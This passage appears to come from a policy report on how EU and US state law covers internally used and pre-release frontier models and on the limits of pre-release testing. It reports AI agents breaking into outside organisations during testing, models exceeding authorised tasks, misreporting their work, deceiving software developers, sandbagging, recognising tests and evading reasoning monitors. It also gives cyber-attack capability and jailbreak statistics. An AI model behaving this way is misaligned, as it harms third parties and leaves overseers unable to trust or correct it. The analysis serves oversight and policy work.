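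Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo doubts that an AI company could exempt everything in its laboratory by calling it research, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research. He explains the difference using REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats research as scientific if a laboratory does it under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and as product-oriented if it aims to develop a product or improve production.

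By analogy, the exception would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that helps make the training of commercial models more efficient. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly science despite its enormous size, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A discovery made out of curiosity can also be used in a product within a year.

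Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that happens before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering only the period before any use, internal or external. On that reading, if a company's engineers in Dublin started using its unreleased assistant for real work, the exemption would end.

#### How this applies to the July incident

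Even if Pistillo is right, the Act may not have covered the main model in July. OpenAI was training and testing the model, and its account does not describe staff using it for ordinary work. Article 2(8) could therefore exclude the activity that went wrong. The Commission would also have to show a connection with the EU, such as staff or output there.

The Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model. It could therefore also argue that the duties for a model on the EU market already covered Internal Model 1, if both came from the same run. OpenAI has described the two as comparable in scale but has not said whether they share a pre-training run.

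Without such a link, the Act is more likely to cover real use of an internal model by European staff than an experiment on a model that nobody plans to release.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in Congress, and found three gaps in how these measures deal with internal deployment.

The first problem is unclear scope. Kwon and Casper also think the EU's rules would cover most internal systems, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their view is not independent of it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a different problem. It would require all covered developers to take part in the government's testing programme and ban deployment by those that don't, but it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. The ban would therefore never apply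 to a model kept inside the company.

The second gap comes from rules that treat a model as a finished product. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January and then trains it further every day on the company's own code. By March the model may be able to do things that nobody assessed, even though no single day's change seemed important. Staff may also have made several variants of it for different jobs. The EU requires developers to reassess a model after material changes, such as access to more tools. That suits a continually changing model better than a fixed schedule would, although the developer judges which changes are material.

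The third gap is a lack of information. A regulator can demand documents only from a company that the law covers, but it may need those documents to find out whether the law covers the company. The EU's system has a version of this problem. For a model kept inside the company, the AI Office gets no Model Report and mainly sees the company's general Framework, plus reports of serious incidents. It may first learn that a model exists from a report of an accident.

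### What California and New York require

California and New York address internal use more explicitly than the EU does. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only when outsiders get access to it. But Kwon and Casper read the texts in January 2026 and found that both laws contain separate duties for internal use.

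A large developer's published safety framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential summary of those internal risks every quarter. The laws differ in other respects:

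| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

Neither law defines "extensively" or specifies how many people must use a model, or how much work they must do with it, to meet the threshold. A company with ten researchers trying out a model is probably below the threshold, and one whose engineers all rely on it every day is probably above it.

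The states also receive only summaries of the test results, and neither law gives officials a technical way to check their accuracy. In OpenAI's case, even an honest summary might have left out the warnings of May and June, because not everyone who saw them understood them. California's whistleblower protection could help if staff recognise the danger and their managers ignore it.

### The case against earlier rules

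Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased models secret. A model that speeds up research may be more valuable than anything the company sells, and a regulator's file on how it works would attract spies and competitors. Even METR, which wants more transparency, accepts that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides some security. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, medicines and nuclear plants already handle secrets of this kind. But those regulators needed secure facilities and expert staff, which the new AI bodies have only begun to acquire.

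Earlier rules could also hold back research. Developers run large numbers of experiments, most of them harmless, and reporting each one would take time for little benefit. More awkwardly, the rules could discourage safety testing. In the July incident, OpenAI was testing what its models could do and which safeguards they would need, and it had reduced the safeguards for that purpose. If the law made such tests slow or legally risky, developers might run fewer of them and release models they understood less well.

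The state would avoid most of this problem if it let developers run dangerous tests without permission, as long as they isolate the models properly and monitor what the models do. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind for itself, and now monitors the written reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests that involve tools. After a very serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

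OpenAI's interest in avoiding harm from its own agents did not stop it from missing or misjudging the warnings in May. The company was itself a victim of those agents, and the repairs delayed its research at considerable cost, so opponents of regulation can point to these changes as proof that companies have enough reason to act on their own. Hugging Face, however, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

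The hardest practical problem is deciding when a rule should start to apply, since a model can gradually go from an experiment to a tool that a whole company depends on. Kwon and Casper suggest two kinds of trigger. The first is based on whether the company relies on the model for important work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The second is a simple quantity, such as the total computing power used to run the model. Officials could measure that more easily, but it might not track danger very well.

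The July incident shows how much the choice of trigger matters. A rule based on important work would probably have missed Internal Model 1, which was still in testing, while one based on reduced safeguards would have covered it from the start. A limit on computing power might also have worked, because the agents that drove the incident used unusually large amounts of reasoning, but a regulator could not have known in advance where to set the limit. Reduced safeguards are therefore the most promising of these triggers, although developers would have to report honestly when they had switched safeguards off.

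### What would settle the question

The EU's Court of Justice would probably rule on this only if the Commission took action over an internal model and the developer challenged that action, which could take years. EU legislators could settle the matter more directly by adding the putting into service of general-purpose models to Article 2(1)(a), or by expressly excluding it.

The Commission could give companies guidance much sooner. It could explain whether using the coding assistant in Dublin counts as placing its model on the market, which processes are "purely internal", and when testing under Article 2(8) ends and use begins. California could publish examples of "extensive" internal use. Neither the guidance nor the examples would bind a court, but developers could at least plan around them.

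Whether the law should cover the period before release depends partly on how often things go wrong then. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing misbehaviour during training, evaluation or deployment. Under a useful standard, developers would report the stage at which an incident happened, which safeguards were on, how long they took to notice it and who was harmed.

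A record of incidents would also have to include the number of times the model was run. In an invented example with a hundredfold difference like the one OpenAI measured, a model tries to break into something once in 1,000 runs without its public safeguards and once in 100,000 runs with them. If the developer's staff run it 100,000 times without the safeguards and customers run it 100 million times with them, the staff will see about 100 attempts and the customers about 1,000. A government would need both the number of attempts and the number of runs to see that each internal run was a hundred times as dangerous, even though most of the attempts came after release.

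## Whether tests before release can find the dangers

Testers can run a model only a limited number of times before its release, and they have to guess in advance what to look for. Every proposal for testing before release, voluntary or compulsory, assumes that they can still find a danger before users or attackers do. They clearly can for some dangers, as AISI's tests in 2026 showed when they found that certain models could break into simulated computer networks without human help. Tests are much worse at showing that a model's safeguards will hold, or that it won't do something nobody asked for.

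### Measuring what a model can do

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous if it tries. Testers choose an ability, such as breaking into a company's network, and build tasks that require it. They usually switch off the safeguards, give the model some tools, let it attempt each task several times and count the successes. They also cap the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, in each attempt, which limits how long the model can work.

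AISI's simpler cyber tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The harder tests are "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

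No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, and progress on the ranges has been quick since then:

| Model | Range | Completed attacks | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
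| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Restricted release only |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Restricted release only |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 | Restricted release only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | None | Already released |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | Released three months before AISI published the result |
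| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Tested days before release |

The May figures come from Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and the Zero Energy results from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. (GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short.)

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. GPT-6.2 Astra found a complete route in every run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

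### What a failed attempt proves

A success shows that the ability exists, but a failure shows much less. If a model's real chance of success is *p*, its chance of failing *n* independent attempts in a row is

*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

If testers make ten attempts at a task, a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all of them about 35 percent of the time. Even a model with a 26 percent success rate will fail all ten about one time in twenty. An attacker may not be limited to ten attempts. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, an attacker making a thousand attempts would expect ten successes, while testers making ten would most likely see none.

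Small samples also make comparisons between models uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a real success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so the newer Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six may be partly luck. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had succeeded on it before.

The earlier version's failure on Cooling Tower shows that a negative result can be weak evidence of safety. AISI warned in April that the failure did "not necessarily show" that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer version completed the whole attack about a month later.

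Test results also depend on the token budget. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and the model was still making progress at that limit. AISI later reported that a higher limit changes how capable a model appears and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve. Better supporting software or human guidance could raise the results further.

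Testers can also reach different conclusions because they choose different targets. In September, the security company Irregular wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that the same model had got through a hardened network in every completed run. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since AISI had left out some protections that a real company might use. But Irregular's statement alone would have been poor grounds for a release decision, and OpenAI did not rely on it. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own investigation found that the model could escape from a browser and take control of the computer running it. OpenAI gave the model the highest cyber risk rating in its safety framework.

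AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Even experts who build the tests can be wrong about what the next model will fail at, which is a problem for any rule that lets a developer skip a test because a danger seems remote.

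### When a success says less than it seems

Testers have to check successes too. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may reach the answer through a fault in the test instead of by the skill the test is meant to measure, and a bare score doesn't distinguish the two. Someone has to read the record of what the model did, which can be very long. (AISI has published software to help with this.)

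In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services directly from their starting point, although they still had no passwords. AISI's results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of how they would get in. AISI plans to fix the router and test both starting positions separately.

The range also had no security staff to notice the attack, no cloud services and no real users, and the models had a narrow goal, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results do not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major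 Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The absence of security staff from the test is little reassurance for a company that has weaker protection and does not monitor its systems at night.

A capability test can establish that a model has an ability, but somebody still has to estimate how much damage the ability would do outside the laboratory. The Zero Energy results would probably be enough under a law where the standard is whether a model can attack hardened systems. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, where the standard is whether a catastrophic risk is imminent, there would still be much to dispute.

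### Trying to get past the safeguards

In a safeguard test, testers try to make a model do what it should refuse, with some or all of its protections on. They may use a fixed list of hostile requests, or have a person or another AI system adapt the requests to the model's replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes both methods. In the fixed test, half the requests came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in training, which shows whether the model had learned to refuse unfamiliar tricks as well as familiar ones. In the adaptive test, the model passed a series of attacks only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. This is a sensible standard, because an attacker needs to get through only once. The tests left out the classifiers that also protect the public version, so they measured only one layer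 of protection.

A high average score can still leave a considerable risk from repeated attacks. In a related test, third parties hid malicious instructions in material that the model was reading, and GPT-6 Astra resisted them 99.79 percent of the time. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through at least once about 19 percent of the time, and one with 1,000 attempts about 88 percent of the time. These figures are simplified, because real attacks are not independent and developers can block an account that keeps trying.

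British testing suggests that safeguards have improved but are still not secure. By late 2025 AISI took far longer to find a general bypass than before, but every system it tested remained vulnerable, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for finding general bypasses of even the best-defended systems. Automation may greatly reduce the effort needed to defeat a safeguard that takes a skilled person several hours. Thousands of hours of testing before launch also failed to find the disputed bypass that led the US government to act against Claude Fable 5.

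### Actions that nobody requested

Testers also study how a model behaves when nobody asks it to cause harm. They give it an ordinary task, include opportunities to misbehave, and watch what it does. The result depends on the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and a small change in the situation can change its behavior.

AISI ran a test of this kind on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It gave the model a security task in a simulated environment and switched off the classifiers designed to block cyberattacks. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also invented identities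 to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The instructions may have contributed to the attacks. The model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. But misunderstanding may not fully explain them. In some cases the model's reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic, and after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, the model still occasionally attacked something else.

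OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. It gave them difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the permitted target. Without the safeguards of the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had designed this test around what it learned from the Hugging Face break-in. The results may conflict because training against a repeat of that incident does not carry over well to other situations, or because the tests offered different incentives to overstep limits.

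Either way, a regulator would have concluded that the newer model was much safer if it had seen only OpenAI's figure, and the reverse if it had seen only AISI's. An outside test is therefore valuable even when the developer has tested for the same danger. OpenAI included AISI's finding in the system card, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement left it out.

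### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models increasingly show signs that they can tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results may reveal little about how it normally behaves. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for GPT-6 Astra, and in a revision a week after release it added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

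Transformer raises the concern that GPT-6 Astra might only have pretended to behave well in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the system card uses only three evaluations to compare how often Astra and its predecessor reason about being tested. The comparison also covers only reasoning that the models write down, and a model could notice that it is being tested without mentioning it.

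A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that the victims are imaginary. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its 29.2 percent figure and concludes only that the model "could attempt" the same behaviour in the real world.

A more troubling possibility is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In some tests, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, and the model could do so without its monitors noticing. This shows that the model can hide an ability when instructed to, but not that it does so unprompted.

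OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and the model's results for biological threats were oddly inconsistent. It improved slightly on OpenAI's harder tests and declined slightly on the easier ones. One outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found mixed results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the best explanation is that the model noticed the tests and held back. This is plausible, but groups that use different tasks would often disagree anyway, and nothing he cites rules out the difference in tasks as the cause.

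Researchers are looking for ways to detect sandbagging, and in December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods. It used an "auditing game", in which one team hides something in a model and another tries to find it. Testers can also make the environment more realistic, but a realistic test would let the model use the internet, and models have attacked real organisations when testers allowed that. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is prudent but gives the model a hint that the network isn't real.

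A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested affects some results much more than others. A model that breaks into a hardened network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. Recognition mainly undermines reassuring results, such as a low score on a dangerous task or good behaviour in a simulation, and those are the results a developer would use to argue for release.

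### Releases that tests have changed

The clearest case of tests stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

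Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, though it had improved in other ways, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training.

The decision held back a major launch, which would have added the model to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It supports the claims that testing before release can find a problem that matters and that companies sometimes act without a legal order. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time, and it is unclear whether it would have made the same choice otherwise. It had just apologised to Australia over its agents' access to government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking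 a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

It is also unclear how serious a fault must be to stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This seems related to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, although it may have been much milder. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has not published the threshold it used.

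Other tests have changed the terms of a release. After finding how capable GPT-6 Astra was at hacking, OpenAI limited its most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. It adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals after finding that they were easier to bypass than before. In 2025 outside evaluators, including CAISI, worked with OpenAI to find and fix security flaws in its agents, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had early access to one of these agents, ChatGPT Agent, but found new vulnerabilities when it attacked the released version, so this work is partly evidence for testing after release.

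It is harder to show that a government result altered a launch. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when AISI published its findings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the supply-chain attacks, with safeguards designed to block them. It also began to monitor all outside use in which the model works with tools, but according to the system card, this monitoring came from OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that wider access required an extra security review (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). It did not say whether it would have taken these steps without those results. Some of AISI's advice is private, so its influence may be greater than is publicly known.

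A test can be useful even if the developer changes nothing. After seeing the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to disconnect old systems they can't protect. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models trailed the most advanced closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027. Testing a closed model can therefore give defenders some months to prepare for an open-weight model with similar abilities, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

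### Too little time, and a model that keeps changing

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model mid-month. Four days is enough time for twelve attempts if they run in parallel, but hardly enough to investigate an unexpected result. For example, to find out whether the model could also evade human defenders, AISI would have had to recruit defenders, add them to the network and repeat the test.

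The tests also go out of date. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It has said its recent estimates are not robust, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A regulator could still use such an estimate to see that a model is very capable, but could not sensibly use it to set a legal limit at, say, 40 hours.

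Even a correct test result may apply only to the version tested, because developers and customers keep adding tools. Anyone can also fine-tune an open-weight model, which means continuing its training. In October AISI examined open-weight biological models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The method worked, but it may not work against someone who fine-tunes the model afterwards. Testers should therefore fine-tune an open-weight model themselves before reporting that it lacks an ability, though someone else may still fine-tune it more effectively.

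### What monitoring after release can find

Some dangers are too rare for any plausible test to find. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. AISI used 122 runs to compare two of its ranges. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra at work covered more than 54,000 tasks, which is very large for a test but far fewer than a popular model handles every day.

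Users invent purposes that no tester thought of, and they combine a model with other software. Harm that builds up gradually, such as growing dependence on a model's advice, won't appear in a test that lasts a few days. Tests also won't show how criminals share a way around a model's safeguards. Only monitoring after release can find these problems, through automatic checks of what the model does, reports from users and victims, or investigations of accidents.

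Monitoring after release also has weaknesses. It usually reveals a danger after someone has encountered it, and developers do most of it, so the state depends on their reports. Developers of open-weight models can't watch the copies that other people run. Even for models on the developer's own computers, monitoring may be getting harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that the company's monitors read. When instructed to evade these monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

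Better monitoring would also improve the tests. AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing models, but it calls the detection of failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". Testers can look for a repeat of last summer's break-in because somebody noticed and described it. Ziosi sees the same need for evidence in lawmaking. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait, and California's reporting duties are meant to produce evidence that makes this choice easier.

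### Keeping a record of what the tests missed

Nobody outside the developers and the testing bodies can currently say what share of serious dangers pre-release tests find. The value of a review depends heavily on that share, as the break-even calculation for holding releases showed. Outsiders could work it out if testers published a record of each review, written before the release, that listed which dangers they had looked for, in which version of the model and with what budget. Testers could then mark each later incident as a danger they had looked for and missed, or one they had never looked for.

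Two teams that test the same model independently could estimate how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. In an invented example, AISI finds 12 serious flaws, CAISI finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. CAISI has found half of the flaws that AISI found, so it has probably found about half of all the serious flaws, which puts the total at about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. This would be more useful than no estimate, though it will probably be too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

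Testers could measure their skill more directly by searching for planted flaws. A developer would secretly train a weakness or a hidden ability into copies of a model, and the government's team would try to find it under normal testing conditions and time limits. If the team found 14 of 20 planted flaws with a month of access and only 5 with four days, a legislature would have evidence for setting the length of a review. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so testers would need to check the results against the record of real incidents.

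Publication of a flaw would have to wait until the developer had fixed it. The developers and the testing bodies would also have to report their own mistakes, which few organisations do willingly. An independent body with access to incident reports on both sides of the Atlantic could keep the record instead.

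## Which state can reach a model that is withheld, restricted or released elsewhere

A government can test a model, or act on the results, only if it can get hold of the model or pressure its developer. British officials had already tested Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The US government influenced who else could have it, and the European Commission spent two months in meetings before it received an offer.

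### Who had Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Most of the others are technology companies, but they include a bank, JPMorganChase, and a non-profit, the Linux Foundation. All twelve are American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and some partners had been using it for weeks before the announcement. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company did not plan a general release.

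AISI evaluated the model before the launch, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which draws on the Financial Times. Anthropic also worked with the US government to test the model and use it in sensitive departments. At the time, the two were in a dispute, and the government had left Anthropic out of a deal on classified networks after the company refused some military uses, according to Schaefer (2026) in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

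European officials had far less access to the model. The Decoder reports that POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic about the model. Even that agency could not test it. By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company. In their reports on that day's press briefing, Schaefer writes that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access, while Landauro of Reuters writes that the two sides had not yet discussed access.

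That same week, OpenAI offered its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic were subject to the same EU law, so the law alone does not explain why the Commission got one model and not the other.

At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how far Anthropic could see into European systems while ENISA used the model, Mediafax reports. They also had to settle how the European side would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US order of 12 June then cut off foreign users.

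Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 by 10 September, when the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, and that ENISA did not get the newer model. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the agency both GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

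It is hard to say how much the wait harmed Europe. Some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. Europeans still benefited from some of this work, because a repair to the Linux kernel protects European servers too. But companies in California were not going to check the software that a Portuguese bank had written for itself.

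### Whether a restricted release counts as market entry

The AI Act's definition of placing a model on the market does not mention the public, so supply to a single customer may count. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a power company in Munich to check its control software, that would probably have counted, even if nobody else in Europe had the model. Giving it only to a power company in Ohio would not have been supply in the EU. Supply to an American bank with analysts in Frankfurt is a less clear case.

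Outsiders can't tell which of these cases applied in April, because Anthropic did not name the 40 other organisations. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and health care, in more than 15 countries (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The announcement did not list the countries, but if any of them was in the EU, the argument that the model was not on the EU market became much weaker.

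In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the international law firm CMS doubts that the EU had any authority over Mythos in April. CMS has little doubt that Mythos was capable enough to count as a model with systemic risk, but it thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before market entry. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Glasswing was probably not such testing.

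This is the least convincing part of CMS's analysis. The partners were using the model to find and repair flaws in software that people depend on, and Anthropic had already set a price for continued use. That looks more like using a product than testing one, although Anthropic did call the first phase a "research preview", which supports CMS's view.

CMS also thinks the Commission could have designated Mythos as a model with systemic risk without evaluating it, but doubts this would have achieved much. Designation would have determined how heavy Anthropic's duties were, but the company could still have argued that the Act did not apply to a model it had not placed on the EU market.

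According to Mondaq, EU guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access and vetted users, and Project Glasswing can be read as a way of following the Code of Practice. A developer may therefore restrict access as the EU recommends and, by leaving out European partners, also avoid the law behind that recommendation.

### A model used against Europe but not sold there

CMS raises a harder case, in which a developer blocks a model in the EU but someone uses it to hack computers there. The Act covers AI systems outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a criminal outside the EU gets attack code from the model and runs it against a hospital in Lyon. On a literal reading of the Act, the model's output has been used in the EU.

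The Act's wording raises two difficulties for that reading. The clause covers systems, whereas the duties on systemic risk fall on the providers of models. The preamble also refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", and the developer in this example intended its output not to be used there. The literal reading would also cover harmless cases, such as a partner in Seattle using Mythos to write a software fix that European computers later install. On that basis the Act would apply to almost every capable model in the world, which is probably more than its drafters meant. CMS leaves the question open.

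The think tank Pour Demain instead bases its argument on the developer's plans. Farrell argues that the Act applies as early as pre-training to models that a developer plans to offer in the EU, which would give the AI Office some oversight before launch. This fits the Commission's guidelines, but it was harder to apply to Mythos Preview because Anthropic had said it did not plan to release that model generally. The argument is stronger for later models of the same class, which Anthropic did want to offer widely.

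The Commission gave its first answer on 17 April, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice and was therefore obliged to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). That answer depends on Anthropic having signed the Code, which is voluntary, so it would not apply to a developer that had not signed.

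The question may be easier to answer for later models, for a reason that could not have been anticipated in the April discussion. Each Mythos model since June shares its underlying model with a public Fable version, and the Commission counts such versions as one model. If Anthropic offers Fable in the EU, the Act therefore also covers the restricted Mythos version, on the Commission's view. In that case, the AI Office could have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 under Article 92 in September. There is no public sign that it did, and ENISA did not get access.

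### The Commission's answer after the summer's break-ins

The same question is more urgent for the agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations, because they did damage while their developers were still testing them. A Commission official said in October that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said Hugging Face was such a case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

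This position is narrower than the Commission's guidelines, which apply the duties from the start of pre-training, but it also reaches further, because it depends on where the harm occurs and not on where the model was sold. EU competition law already works partly this way, since it can cover foreign companies whose agreements have effects inside the EU. The text of the AI Act has no comparable rule. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers contest the Commission's view. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test that reached the open internet took place in those conditions, and a developer would reply that it had meant to keep the test isolated.

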